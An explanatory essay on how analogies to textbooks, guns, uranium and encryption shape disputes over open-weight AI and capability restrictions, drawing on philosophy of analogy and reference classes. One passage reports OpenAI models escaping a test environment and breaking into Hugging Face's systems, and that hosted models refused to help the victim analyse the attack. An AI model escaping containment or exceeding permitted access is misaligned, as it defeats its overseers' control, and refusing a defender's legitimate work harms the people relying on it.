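# Choosing the right comparison in disputes over dangerous information and AI

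## What is the dispute about, and which comparisons does it turn on?

A capability restriction is any rule or company decision that limits who has access to something an AI model can do. Examples include a chatbot's refusal to answer one question and a government's ban on selling the chips that developers use to train models. Those who favour restrictions mostly fear cyberattacks and biological weapons. Those who oppose them point out that the same capabilities help researchers, businesses and the people who defend against attacks. Nobody has decades of experience with restricting AI, so both camps compare it to printed instructions, guns, uranium and secret codes, which societies have already had to decide how to handle. Each comparison suggests a policy, so much of the argument over AI is about which of these it resembles.

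### The letter of July 2026 and the reply

In the summer of 2026 the dispute centred on open-weight models. A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it behaves. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. In mid-July the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 and promised to publish its weights on 27 July. Several independent rankings placed the model among the three best in the world. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reported that US officials accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, and that the Treasury Secretary spoke of sanctions. The Trump administration had considered restrictions before. PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter* lists several, including an executive order that would have made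 any US company hosting a Chinese model vouch for its security and take responsibility for any breach. Officials who worried about innovation had stopped all of them.

On 24 July Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other organisations published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). It begins by comparing AI with open-source software (programs whose code anyone may read, change and share). In the 1980s, the signers write, open-source pioneers defied the belief that software advances only under tight company control, and software from that community now supports most of the internet. They say the United States faces a similar choice with AI. They concede that developers cannot control weights after releasing them and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they reject prohibition, arguing that attackers will use advanced AI anyway and defenders need models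 of comparable strength. They also argue that having only a few closed models would create single points of failure.

Google and OpenAI signed within days, although both sell mostly closed models. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 companies among the signers by 2 August. Anthropic did not sign.

Anthropic answered on 27 July with a statement by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he agreed with the letter's signers that such models widen access, strengthen competition for some uses and give customers more control. He asked instead for a ban on selling powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He disagreed with the letter's claims that open weights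 necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He doubted the second claim mainly because of biology.

So nobody in this exchange openly supported a ban, but critics thought the two sides agreed less than it seemed. Masnick (2026) titled a post *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* and added in the title that the company "just wants to ban everything that makes them good". Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, whose author claims to be neutral, pointed out that Amodei had praised only open models without dangerous capabilities, while the industry expected open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. The real disagreement is over what should happen to such a model, and neither the letter nor the reply spells out an answer.

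A company's business model also helps predict its position, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*. Nvidia sells more chips when there are more models to run, and Anthropic sells access to models that only it controls. OpenAI and Google, however, signed against what looks like their own interest. Financial interests are a reason to check each side's comparisons carefully, but they don't show that any of the comparisons is wrong.

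### What there is to restrict

A hosted model is one that users reach only through the servers of its developer or another provider. The provider can read a user's requests, refuse them, close the account or switch the model off. An open-weight model runs on hardware that its user owns or rents, and once someone has a copy, the developer can do none of these things. The user can also retrain the copy to remove the developer's safeguards.

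A provider might spot an attacker in its logs, but a government can demand those same logs. Gladstein's central argument for open weights, in *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (2026), is that a dissident who plans a protest with a hosted model leaves a record on a company's servers, which she can avoid by running a model on her own laptop. He admits that models small enough for a phone are still too weak to run the assistants that activists need.

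Someone who wants to limit a capability can act at any of five points.

- A single answer. The provider trains or filters a hosted model so that it refuses certain requests.
- An account. Anthropic bans accounts that it catches distilling its models, though by PPC Land's summary of the company's own footnote it often identifies them only after much of the copying has happened.
- A hosted model as a whole. The developer can hold it back or admit some customers first. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in April 2026 the host, Dwarkesh Patel, described Anthropic's plan for its Mythos model in these terms: US companies would get early access and repair their software before the general release. Governments can intervene here too, as the United States did with an export order in June 2026.
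- Downloadable weights. The developer can decline to publish them. After publication, a government can still forbid companies to host or use the model, which binds the law-abiding ones.
- Chips. Training and running large models takes specialised processors, and a government can control their sale. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, holds that export controls can still work after developers have lost control of published weights, but only at the right chokepoints, meaning scarce and detectable inputs that a would-be builder or user cannot do without.

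The safety tests that Amodei wants would come just before release and would apply to hosted and downloadable models alike.

All five kinds of restriction are complicated by AI being dual use, meaning that the same capability serves harmless and harmful ends. A model that finds flaws in software helps both the owner who wants to repair them and the intruder who wants to exploit them, and the two may type the same request. In July 2026, during a test of hacking ability, OpenAI models escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models. When Hugging Face asked leading hosted models to analyse the attack, they refused, because the material it had to send consisted of real attack commands and the providers couldn't tell a victim from an attacker. So the company ran GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines. Uren quotes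 the company as saying that the model worked through more than 17,000 recorded events and did in hours what would usually take days.

Supporters of open weights can use this story because it shows that refusals can hurt a defender at a bad moment. It is weaker evidence that openness is safer overall. The attacking models were closed, and OpenAI had switched off their safeguards for the test. Uren expects open models to reach similar hacking ability soon, when someone will strip their safeguards too. He cites the UK's AI Security Institute, which had put the leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier.

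### Four comparisons

An analogy is an argument that applies a conclusion about a familiar case, the source, to a new one, the target. A reference class is the set of past cases that someone groups a new case with to predict how it will turn out or decide how to treat it. The choice of class can change the prediction for the same model. The past record looks encouraging if Kimi K3 is classed with freely released software, but a good deal worse if it is classed with weapons technologies that spread beyond their first owners.

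Four comparisons come up again and again.

| Comparison | What AI is, on this view | Feature it stresses | Policy it brings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | A store of knowledge | Much of the content is already public | Free circulation |
| Firearm | A tool that one person can turn on others | Harm depends on who holds it | Licensing of owners, liability for misuse |
| Fissile material | The means to a weapon of mass destruction | Building it takes a scarce input that others can detect | Guarded inputs, inspection |
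| Encryption | Code that protects its users and copies freely | Attackers get it whatever the law says | No controls, since they fail and harm defenders |

Fissile material is uranium or plutonium that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the key can read it.

People on both sides of the dispute over open weights compare AI to guns. Astral Codex Ten reports a slogan among supporters, "when AI is outlawed, only outlaws will have AI", which adapts an old line against gun control. David Wroe, of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, drew the opposite conclusion in an essay reprinted by Open Forum as *Balance of terror*. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, had called for a balance of power as the foundation of safety, and Wroe likened this to giving all 8.3 billion people on Earth very big guns in the hope that the good ones would outshoot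 the bad.

The nuclear comparison comes up mostly in the argument over chips. Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying in January 2026 that selling advanced chips to China was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". Three months later Patel put a milder version to Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, comparing computing power to enriched uranium, which has good and bad uses and which nobody ships abroad freely. Huang called it "a lousy analogy" and objected that China can make chips itself, so they aren't scarce in the way uranium is. Patel replied that Chinese developers complain of a shortage of computing power. Evidence about chip production could narrow this factual disagreement.

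The comparison with encryption draws on the "crypto wars", the long fight over US attempts to control strong encryption. A reader's comment under *OSD 384*, an issue of Open Source Defense's gun-rights newsletter, argues that encryption won more because it was impossible to stop than because of any legal argument, and that AI models running on people's own machines could win in the same way.

The letter's comparison, open-source software, has no row in the table because it combines two that do, the textbook and encryption. It presents AI as shared knowledge that grows by circulating, as the textbook comparison does, and openness as a source of security, as the encryption comparison does. The security claim has drawn the sharper criticism. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024), in *Open-Access AI*, granted that many outsiders can find faults in an open model, as they do in open code. But a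 programmer who finds a bug in open-source software can read the source, often work out why the bug occurs, and send in a repair, while someone who finds a fault in an open-weight model usually lacks the training data, so she can adjust the model but can't rebuild it. They add that the same limit may hold back a bad actor who wants to improve on the model. Wroe makes the more basic objection that outside scrutiny catches accidental flaws, while security experts mainly fear deliberate misuse.

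The last column of the table gives the policy usually drawn from each source, but people draw other policies from the same source. Open Source Defense wants AI treated like guns because it thinks the Second Amendment, the gun-rights clause of the US constitution, rightly spreads dangerous technology among many hands. It also cites nuclear power as an industry that regulation set back by 50 years. Since a source doesn't determine the policy by itself, anyone making a comparison also has to say which feature of the source matters and why.

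Anyone making a comparison also has to say what its target is, because "AI" covers all five of the points at which someone can restrict a capability, and the four comparisons fit different ones. A textbook is most like an answer, or a series of answers, on some subject. A firearm is most like a working model in one person's possession, uranium is most like chips, and encryption software is most like published weights. A person can consistently believe that a chatbot's answer about a virus resembles a library book and that the chips used to train the chatbot deserve guarding. Much of the argument between Huang and Patel, or between the signers and Amodei, mixes these targets together.

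People also use comparisons for two different purposes: to predict what will happen and to argue for what should be done. "Only outlaws will have AI" is a prediction about who would obey a ban, and the letter's warning that premature restrictions would drive innovation overseas is another. Facts can support or refute such claims. The appeal to the Second Amendment is an argument about what should be done, since a right to own something doesn't depend on ownership making everyone safer. Wroe makes this distinction when he calls the gun-rights slogan a principle about self-defence and not a policy for reducing harm. Someone might correctly predict from the history of encryption that weights will leak despite controls, but that wouldn't settle whether the controls are worth having.

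Underneath the comparisons lie six criteria on which people judge whether to restrict a capability:

- How much help does the model give an attacker beyond what he could get without it? The usual name for this is marginal uplift.
- How much harm could one person or a small group do with that help?
- How much do defenders gain from the same capability, and do they gain it in time?
- Does building or using the capability depend on something scarce enough to guard?
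- Can anyone enforce the restriction, including against people in other countries?
- Can anyone undo the release, or the restriction, if it turns out to be a mistake?

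## What makes one thing a fair comparison for another?

One person may class Kimi K3 with free software and another with weapons technologies, and both may have their history right. The model belongs to both classes and many others, and the two people can't learn which one to use from the records of either class.

### One case in several classes

Someone may fear, for example, that criminals will make serious use of a newly published tool within a year. The share of past cases in a class where this happened estimates the probability that it will happen for a member of that class. But the new tool may belong to two classes with different shares, and if neither class lies wholly inside the other, there is no single figure to give for the tool. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

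Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, repeat an old example about a rodeo. A thousand people attended and only ten of them paid. Ten were boy scouts, of whom nine paid, and three were Canadians, of whom two paid. Did Alfred, a Canadian scout, sneak in? The probability is 99% if he counts as an attendee, 10% if he counts as a scout and 33% if he counts as a Canadian. He was the only Canadian scout there, so no record exists for the class that fits him best. (Taken literally, the numbers do give him away. Nine paying scouts and two paying Canadians make eleven, only ten people paid, so one payer was both, and that can only be Alfred. The example needs slightly different figures, but its point survives.)

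In 1949 the philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. This is sensible and rules out some bad choices, such as judging Alfred by the whole crowd when better information is available. But narrower classes usually contain fewer cases, which makes their statistics less reliable, as some invented figures for hacking tools show. The last column gives the range of underlying rates consistent with each count at the usual 95% confidence level.

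| Class of past tools | Cases | Seriously misused | Rate | Range left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All security tools | 1,000 | 40 | 4% | 3–5% |
| Tools that automate break-ins | 50 | 10 | 20% | 10–34% |
| Tools that automate break-ins and need no expert | 3 | 2 | 67% | 9–99% |
| Tools that a large company released | 200 | 4 | 2% | 1–5% |

Suppose the new tool automates break-ins, needs no expert and comes from a large company. From the first row to the third, the classes resemble the tool more closely but give less reliable estimates. The third has only three cases, which are compatible with almost any rate. Following Reichenbach's advice would mean using the second row. But the new tool also belongs to the class in the fourth row, which has more cases and a rate ten times lower. If none of the 50 tools in the second row came from a large company, there is no record of tools in both classes,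 and his advice doesn't settle which class to use. In principle, one could look for a class so uniform that dividing it further would not change the probability, but Roth and Tolbert note that nobody can find or even verify such a class with a finite amount of data.

The philosopher Alan Hájek, from whom Roth and Tolbert adapt their definition, argues that the reference class problem affects the main rival views of probability as well as frequentism, the view that a probability is how often something happens within a class. Some versions of the rival views avoid the problem, but only by leaving it unclear why anyone should let probabilities guide beliefs and actions. For instance, if a probability is just whatever confidence a person happens to have, she needs no reference class, but nobody else has a reason to adopt her number. Hájek thinks that half of the problem goes away once we accept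 that every probability is conditional on something. P(X | A) and P(X | B) are then correct answers to two different questions, and there is no further fact about "the" probability of X. The other half remains, because a person who has to act still needs to know which of the two to act on.

Roth and Tolbert's own contribution concerns people who make thousands of predictions at once. Suppose a hospital has two statistical models that predict which patients will return within twelve weeks. Both match the record for every group anyone has checked, yet they often give the same patient very different odds. The hospital can take all the patients on whom the models differ by more than some margin and split them by which model gives the higher figure. At least one of the two groups must be large enough to measure. Within it, the models' average predictions differ by more than the margin, so whatever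 share of those patients returned, at least one model is wrong by more than half the margin. This group is a new reference class that shows a model is faulty, and correcting the model on that group makes it more accurate overall. The hospital can repeat this until the models nearly agree, which must happen eventually because each correction removes at least a certain amount of error and the error can't fall below zero. In the paper's illustration, two fairly accurate models come to agree within five percentage points on 95% of cases after at most 800 rounds and about 34,000 data points.

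With enough data, two people can't keep equally well-supported predictive models that disagree about a large part of the population. This doesn't settle disagreement about a single prediction, as the paper acknowledges. Deciding whether to publish an AI model's weights is close to making a single prediction, because comparable releases are few and differ from one another, and nobody has thousands of recorded outcomes to check a forecast against.

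### Odds of catastrophe from past cases

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), Freitas-Groff tried to use reference classes to estimate a prior for human extinction caused by superhuman AI, meaning a starting probability that people adjust as they weigh further arguments. No such AI had existed, so he collected classes to which its arrival would loosely belong: the appearance of a species much more intelligent than those before it, other threats that people have said could end humanity, earlier inventions, defective products and existing AI systems. Depending on how he combined them, the prior for extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. His estimates of the share of humanity's present resources that such an AI would control ranged from 5% to 60%, based partly on a further class of governments and corporations.

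The estimated risk depends mostly on which class is chosen. Over fifty years, the class of newly intelligent species gives an average extinction risk of 6.7%, while the class of known threats such as asteroids gives about 0.005%, more than a thousand times lower. Estimates also vary within a class, even when they use the same fossil evidence. About half of all species of very large animals died out shortly after humans reached them, which suggests a figure of 50% if humans are the only relevant intelligent species. But other great apes are intelligent too, and as far as Freitas-Groff knows, they have wiped out no species. Averaging over the eight great ape species lowers the figure to 6.25%, and averaging over some 450 primates lowers it to 0.11%.

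Freitas-Groff calls the exercise rough and full of judgment calls, and means it to start a conversation. He thinks the objection that two sides will just trade competing reference classes ("reference-class tennis") is only partly right, because readers can at least see which class someone must rely on to reach a high or low number. For example, someone who starts from what humans did to other animals should worry more.

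The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor deny that such numbers can support policy at all. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they write that extinction by AI has no reference class, though they add that this is "a matter of degree, not kind". They treat a coin toss as the easiest case, because past tosses are an excellent guide. Estimates for car accidents might vary by 20% with the choice of data, which is good enough for an insurer. Political events are harder. Greece's possible exit from the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. They consider extinction by AI harder than any of these. They argue that we can learn nothing from animal extinctions and industrial accidents about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or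 lose control of it, which are the main unknowns.

They make an exception for asteroids. Nobody has watched a civilisation-ending impact, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small ones. They can extrapolate to the large ones because they know how an asteroid's energy relates to how often such asteroids arrive, and there is no such relation for AI.

The two positions are closer on the numbers than they sound. A range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 is about what one would expect if no reference class fits well. They disagree about what to do with that range. Freitas-Groff thinks it justifies concern without speculation. Narayanan and Kapoor think that a government which limits people's freedom, for instance by restricting open models, owes them a justification that reasonable people can't reject, and that a guess doesn't meet that standard. A reader commenting under their essay points out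 that if the forecasts are so poor, Narayanan and Kapoor can hardly be confident in their own claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. Their answer, as far as they give one, is that whoever wants the restriction bears the burden of proof, which is a principle about liberty that no reference class could establish or refute.

### What carries an analogy

A class can be the wrong comparison even when there are good statistics on it. Roth and Tolbert retell a story by the historian John Hope Franklin, a black member of a Washington club where most of the attendants were black. A white woman mistook him for an attendant and ordered him to fetch her coat. Her guess might have been statistically reasonable if she had known nothing except his race. But all the attendants wore uniforms and he did not. The uniform separated attendants from members, and she could not have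 learned that from more statistics on race.

When few similar cases exist, people usually reason from a single one instead of using statistics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) sets out the terms that the economist John Maynard Keynes introduced for this in 1921. The positive analogy consists of the features that the source (the known case) and the target (the case in question) are known to share. The negative analogy consists of their known differences. The neutral analogy consists of features of the source that the target may or may not have, and the conclusion is always that the target has one of these.

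In 1966 the philosopher Mary Hesse arranged such arguments in a table with a column for each side. Laid out her way, Thomas Reid's argument of 1785 for life on other planets looks like this:

| Earth (source) | Mars (target) |
|---|---|
| Orbits the sun | Orbits the sun |
| Has a moon | Has moons |
| Turns on an axis | Turns on an axis |
| Is subject to gravity | Is subject to gravity |
| Supports life | May support life |

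Hesse called the similarities and differences between the two things, which run across a row, horizontal relations. Vertical relations run down a column and connect the features of one thing with each other, as a cause connects with its effect. The similarities in Reid's rows are correct, but they don't explain why a planet that turns on an axis should have life.

Counting the rows of such a table is an unreliable way to judge it, although John Stuart Mill thought that every resemblance not known to be irrelevant adds some probability to the conclusion. It is unclear what the count would measure. Pietsch, in *A causal approach to analogy*, asks how anyone could weigh a shared colour against a difference in size. Counting also lets in worthless arguments. For example, "has the same colour as", applied to swans, obeys the same logical rules as "has the same length as", applied to line segments.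 Swans of the same colour tend to gather in groups, but that is no reason to conclude that line segments of the same length do too.

A closer match can even make an argument weaker. Scientists have found microbes in frozen lakes in Antarctica, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. The lakes are more like Mars today, which is very cold, than Mars 3.5 billion years ago, which was warmer. But cold makes life less likely, so the microbes are better evidence for life on the warmer Mars of the past.

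Hesse's remedy was to check how the features within each column are connected. She required that the features in the source be causally connected to the one being inferred, and that there be no strong reason to deny that the same connection could hold in the target. She also ruled out analogies with an essential difference, where the target is known to lack a feature central to how the source works. For example, physicists once reasoned about heat as if it were a fluid, but a fluid keeps its quantity as it flows, and they found that heat does not. Hesse held that this difference was essential.

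Both conditions are on the right track but slightly too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with laboratory electricity, such as the colour of its light and its crooked path, and guessed that pointed metal would attract lightning too. He knew of no cause connecting the twelve properties with the thirteenth, but his guess was still reasonable, and he called for an experiment to test it. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* objects to the condition about essential differences because a difference is essential only relative to a particular conclusion. A box differs from a rectangle in many basic ways, yet a square encloses the most area of any rectangle with a given perimeter, and this is a good reason to suspect that a cube encloses the most volume of any box with a given surface area. One has to look at the proof about squares, see which assumptions it uses,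 and ask whether any of them fails for boxes.

Norton, in *The Material Theory of Induction*, expects such repairs never to end. He thinks that no general form separates good analogies from bad ones, and that each inference is supported by some local fact about the things compared. Galileo saw points of light on the dark part of the moon, ahead of the advancing edge of sunlight, which grew until they joined it. Mountain tops on Earth catch the dawn in the same way, so he concluded that the moon has mountains. The Earth plays almost no part in this inference, even though it looks like a textbook analogy. The inference depends on the fact that the moving dark patches on the moon are shadows cast by straight rays of light. Galileo could equally have used the example of a head turning towards a lantern, with the tip of the nose lit first.

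Norton's other examples show how people act on this view. Engineers often infer how fast a hot gas loses heat to the walls of a pipe, which is hard to measure, from how much friction slows the gas, which is easy to measure. They assume that one mechanism transfers both heat and momentum. To find out how far to trust the comparison, they ran measurements rather than consulting a theory of analogy. They learned that the comparison fails for liquids and for smoothly flowing gases, and holds only roughly for turbulent gases.

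The *Stanford Encyclopedia* objects that if Norton is right, most analogical arguments have no useful standard to meet, because often nobody knows what the supporting fact is. That objection seems fair in Reid's case, since he had no way of finding out. It is less of a worry when people can investigate, and from Norton's view they at least know what to look for.

### From predicting to recommending

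All of these examples end in a prediction, and for predictions the vertical relation has to be causal, or at least a correlation with some cause behind it. Pietsch gives the example of testing drugs on mice. He first says that the result carries over to people if and only if the differences between mice and people are causally irrelevant to it. He then qualifies this, since two relevant differences can cancel out, and a factor that is irrelevant in one setting may matter in another.

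Someone who says that AI should have the same rules as guns is claiming that whatever justifies the rules for guns also justifies them for AI. Lawyers often argue this way. In 1932 Britain's House of Lords held a manufacturer liable to a woman who fell ill after drinking ginger beer from a bottle with a dead snail in it. The court reasoned that the manufacturer owed her reasonable care because carelessness could foreseeably hurt her and she had no chance to inspect the drink first. A later court applied the principle to engineers whose negligent repair brought down a lift. Another court refused to apply it to a workman injured by a defective crane, because he had been able to examine the crane and knew about its defects. A lift has far more in common with a crane than with a bottle of ginger beer, but the courts treated it like the ginger beer because what mattered was whether the victim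 could have checked for the danger.

A comparison holds only if the target shares the feature that explains why people treat the source as they do. This feature can be called the deciding property. Sunstein (2021), in *Analogical Reasoning*, describes five steps in a legal analogy: (1) the source has certain features; (2) the target shares some of them and may have others; (3) the law treats the source in a certain way; (4) some principle explains why it does; and (5) the target falls under that principle, so the law should treat it likewise. The deciding property is identified at the fourth step, which Sunstein calls the crucial one and the most difficult. He thinks it is manageable because people can often agree on a modest principle without agreeing on a deeper theory. For example, a libertarian and a utilitarian may both accept that a drinker who can't see into the bottle deserves protection.

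Larry Alexander, another legal scholar, had attacked an earlier version of this account. Alexander's *Bad Beginnings* points out that everything is like and unlike everything else in countless ways, so we need a norm to tell which likenesses matter. If the norm is a rule that a court or legislature has laid down, we simply apply it, but if it is a moral principle, we have to defend it as one. Either way, the answer comes from the norm, and the earlier case adds nothing.

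He also thinks that reasoning from cases goes badly wrong when the earlier cases were mistakes. He imagines a zoologist who has to classify a seal and must accept a predecessor's list, which puts flounders, whales and porpoises under "fish" and bats, pigs and elephants under "mammals". The zoologist can find ways in which a seal is like a porpoise and ways in which it is like a bat. Only the correct principle for telling fish from mammals would help, and the zoologist can't use it because it contradicts the list.

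This objection is strong against judges who treat past decisions as fixed. It is weaker in policy arguments, where nobody has to accept those decisions. Alexander allows that examples have a place in ordinary moral reasoning, where we use them to think of principles and test them, and can reject an example that looks mistaken. Comparing AI with encryption can suggest a principle, such as not forbidding what you can't stop, and other cases can then show whether anyone really believes it. But if Alexander is right, "we allow this for textbooks" is never a complete argument. It also needs a good reason for allowing it in textbooks, and society may turn out to be wrong to do so.

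### A four-step test

These accounts disagree about a good deal, but they ask for much the same checks.

1. State the inference. Name the source, the target and the conclusion, and say whether the conclusion is a prediction or a recommendation.
2. Find out why people treat the source as they do, or, for a prediction, what made it turn out as it did.
3. Check whether the target has that deciding property.
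4. Look for defeating differences, meaning features of the target that would have changed the treatment or the outcome of the source if the source had had them.

The first step is needed because nobody can identify Hesse's "essential" differences until the conclusion has been stated. The second is Sunstein's fourth step, widened to include the causes that Hesse and Pietsch ask for. The third follows Norton in treating the matter as a question of fact wherever it is one. The fourth keeps what is right in Hesse's no-essential-difference condition and applies it by imagining the source with the extra feature and asking whether we would still treat it the same way. For example, if the bottle had been clear glass with the snail in plain view, the drinker could have checked and the manufacturer would have had a much better defence, but changing the drink to lemonade would have made no difference.

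People who apply the test may still disagree because they answer the second step differently. A recommendation usually includes a prediction, so a single comparison may need testing twice. A failed comparison also doesn't show that its conclusion is false. The rule for textbooks might suit AI for reasons unrelated to textbooks.

### Is "a model is like a textbook" a fair comparison?

The claim that a model is like a textbook, so it should circulate freely, could be about one answer from a chatbot or about an open-weight model. If it is about one answer, it means that the provider shouldn't refuse to give it. If it is about an open-weight model, it means that nobody should stop the developer from publishing the weights. The second version is more ambitious and is the one at issue in the letter of July 2026, so we can read the claim as a recommendation that, since we let people publish textbooks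 that explain dangerous science, we should let developers publish models that can explain it.

Governments keep weapon designs secret, so there must be some reason we let textbooks circulate beyond the fact that they contain information. There are at least four plausible reasons. Most of what is in a textbook is available elsewhere, so suppressing one book would achieve little. The reader still has to do the hard part, which takes skill, equipment and materials. Many students benefit for every person who might misuse the book. And people have a right to publish and to read, whatever the balance of harms. A supporter of the comparison may hold any or all of these, and the third step is different for each.

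People often compare a model's dangerous answer to a library book, because models learn largely from public text and every fact in the answer may already be in a library. The argument for leaving the book available is that suppressing it would achieve little. That argument applies to the model only if withholding its answer would also achieve little, which doesn't follow from the facts being public. Someone with a whole library may not know which book to open, or which of two conflicting accounts is wrong. The comparison therefore depends on marginal uplift, which is how much the answer helps someone beyond what they could already do with public sources. Until somebody measures that, we don't know whether the book and the model are alike in this respect.

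The second answer already looks doubtful for computer security, because OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems themselves, which a textbook cannot do. Biology is less clear, because somebody still has to do the laboratory work, and the risk depends on how much of the necessary skill a model can teach. The third answer requires estimating both benefits and harms, and who receives them. Anyone who gives the fourth answer, a right to read, has to argue that the right covers running a program that responds to the user, which no experiment could settle.

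Many differences between a book and a model, such as their age or whether they are stored on paper or as a file of numbers, don't affect whether the comparison is fair. Others might. A model adapts its explanation to the person asking, spots mistakes and suggests what to try next. A hosted model can also refuse one question and answer the rest, which a printed book can't do, so withholding the dangerous part deprives other readers of less than banning a book would. This ability to refuse selectively is a reason to favour refusals by hosted models, but it disappears once the weights are public.

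We can judge the first difference by imagining a source that shares it, such as a chemistry textbook that comes with a patient tutor who will help any reader with any project, never asks what it is for, and can't be dismissed. Most people would want to know how good the tutor was before deciding whether a library should lend the book out. Finding out how good a tutor the model is requires comparing people who have it with similar people who have only books and a search engine.

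## Why do arguments over comparisons stall?

People who hear that a model is like a textbook rarely ask for that experiment. They usually answer with a comparison of their own. Someone says the model is more like a gun, and the first speaker replies that people once said that about encryption too. Each comparison may fit in some respect, and neither speaker has said what would show that their comparison doesn't apply, so the argument can go on without being resolved.

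### Reference class tennis

This kind of exchange is known as reference class tennis. The phrase goes back at least to arguments on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, around a 2012 dispute between Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked on AI risk at the Singularity Institute. Karnofsky had suggested that developers could build "tool AI", which works out an answer and leaves the user to act on it, as Google Maps suggests a route but doesn't drive the car. Yudkowsky paraphrased him as saying that technology tends to develop this way, so other possibilities were hardly worth discussing. Yudkowsky objected that tools like Google Maps resemble each other far more than any of them resembles a strong AI. He added that plenty of software gives no advice at all, and that other people had their own favourite reference classes.

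Yudkowsky wanted to discuss designs instead of comparisons. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had a more favorable view than Yudkowsky of an AI that only answers questions, but Yudkowsky found that they could make progress. Each would propose a particular way to build the system and ask how it would work, and neither claimed that things always turn out a certain way.

One reader replied that this was another move in the same game, because Yudkowsky had put AI in the class of things best understood from their details rather than from the record of similar things, and had then claimed not to be playing. Yudkowsky answered that by this logic baldness is a hair colour. He listed three signs of the game: everyone favours a different class, the new thing is less like the members of any proposed class than they are like each other, and the speaker cites the class to end the discussion. His early example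 was Socrates, who argues in Plato's *Phaedo* that since waking comes from sleeping and sleeping from waking, the living must come from the dead.

Another reader pointed out that, by these marks, only people who reason badly are playing. Calling an argument reference class tennis therefore assumes that it is a bad one. Yudkowsky acknowledged that the second mark was debatable in Karnofsky's case and said he saw only forgivable traces of the third.

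The retort is right that "this is like nothing before" is a claim about the record and needs defending, but that doesn't make discussing mechanisms useless. Someone who says that a developer can't recall published weights is describing a mechanism, and she knows about it because people have been copying files for decades. Her argument also uses past cases, but only to support one step, where the likeness is close and easy to check. Karnofsky's class had to support a forecast about a whole technology, and it turned out to be a poor guide, since developers went on to build models that act, including the ones that broke into Hugging Face, as well as models that advise.

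### Could people do without analogies?

Matthew Barnett, a researcher who writes about the future of AI, argued in 2024 for dropping most analogies about AI risk. He listed ten, including a superior alien species invited to serve us, an engineered virus and nuclear weapons. He complained that people learn almost nothing from them about how real systems behave, yet come away feeling that they have a model of it. He also thought that people choose analogies to suit the impression they want to give. In one interview, the researcher Ajeya Cotra relayed a comparison between training an AI and raising a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when small and tear off your face when grown. Barnett asked why it should be a chimpanzee rather than a golden retriever. The chimpanzee comparison shows that a well-behaved AI could turn out dangerous, but it gives no reason to think this likely.

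Barnett then said he expected AI systems to develop inside human society and fit into it, and called this a straightforward extrapolation of current trends. A commenter replied that this was reasoning by analogy with the steps hidden, because somebody has to decide which trend to extend and what shape it will take, so it is no easier to check than the chimpanzee comparison. Forecasters similarly reply that anyone who wants a probability has to start from some record, and that a reference class is a more systematic analogy. People can still pick the class that suits them, but they can also try several and report how much the answer changes, as Freitas-Groff did. Barnett accepts this use if people look for all the relevant cases and not only the ones that suit them.

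The computer scientist Boaz Barak takes a milder line in *Metaphors for AI, and why I don't like them*. He distrusts articles that use a comparison to dismiss AI as nothing new, and equally those that use one to make predictions with certainty. One of his targets is the "stochastic parrot", the idea that a language model only stitches together word sequences from its training text. The comparison has some basis, since models do learn by predicting text. But in Barak's comparison of two versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, a small improvement in prediction came with an enormous improvement in an ability that people care about. The larger version gave the right next word (or piece of a word) a probability of about 18%, compared with 14% for the smaller one, but it scored 94% on three-digit subtraction, compared with 9%.

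Barak would allow claims of the form "This aspect of AI is like X", or claims about one type of system used in one way. This concedes little, because narrow claims leave less to dispute. An opponent can answer "AI is like uranium" by pointing to any of many differences, but "advanced chips are like enriched uranium in that few countries can make them" can be wrong in only a few ways.

### Do comparisons change policy?

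Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar, thinks comparisons matter a great deal. If he is right, it also matters that arguments over them stall. His review, LawAI's *AI is Like…*, collects 55 analogies for AI, from brain and alien to pollutant and strategic asset, and describes five stages at which analogies can influence a technology. They affect what engineers build, which scholars study the technology's effects, which problems reach the political agenda, which remedies officials consider, and how legislators and courts classify the technology.

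The last of these stages has the clearest examples. Section 230 of a 1996 US law protects online services from liability for what their users post. A court might extend some of that protection to a chatbot if it regards the chatbot as a kind of search engine, but would leave the developer liable if it regards the chatbot as the author of its answers. Maas also discusses the release of models that people could misuse. Some compare AI research to open science, where researchers share findings whatever the risk, and others to computer security, where publishing a flaw has usually helped defenders. He warns that both comparisons may mislead, because many of the weaknesses that AI could exploit are social and much harder to patch than software.

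Maas holds that an analogy can't be wrong, only more or less suited to a purpose. That seems too generous, because a comparison that implies a prediction can be wrong when the prediction is. His own list of dangers also includes analogies that credit a technology with features it doesn't have.

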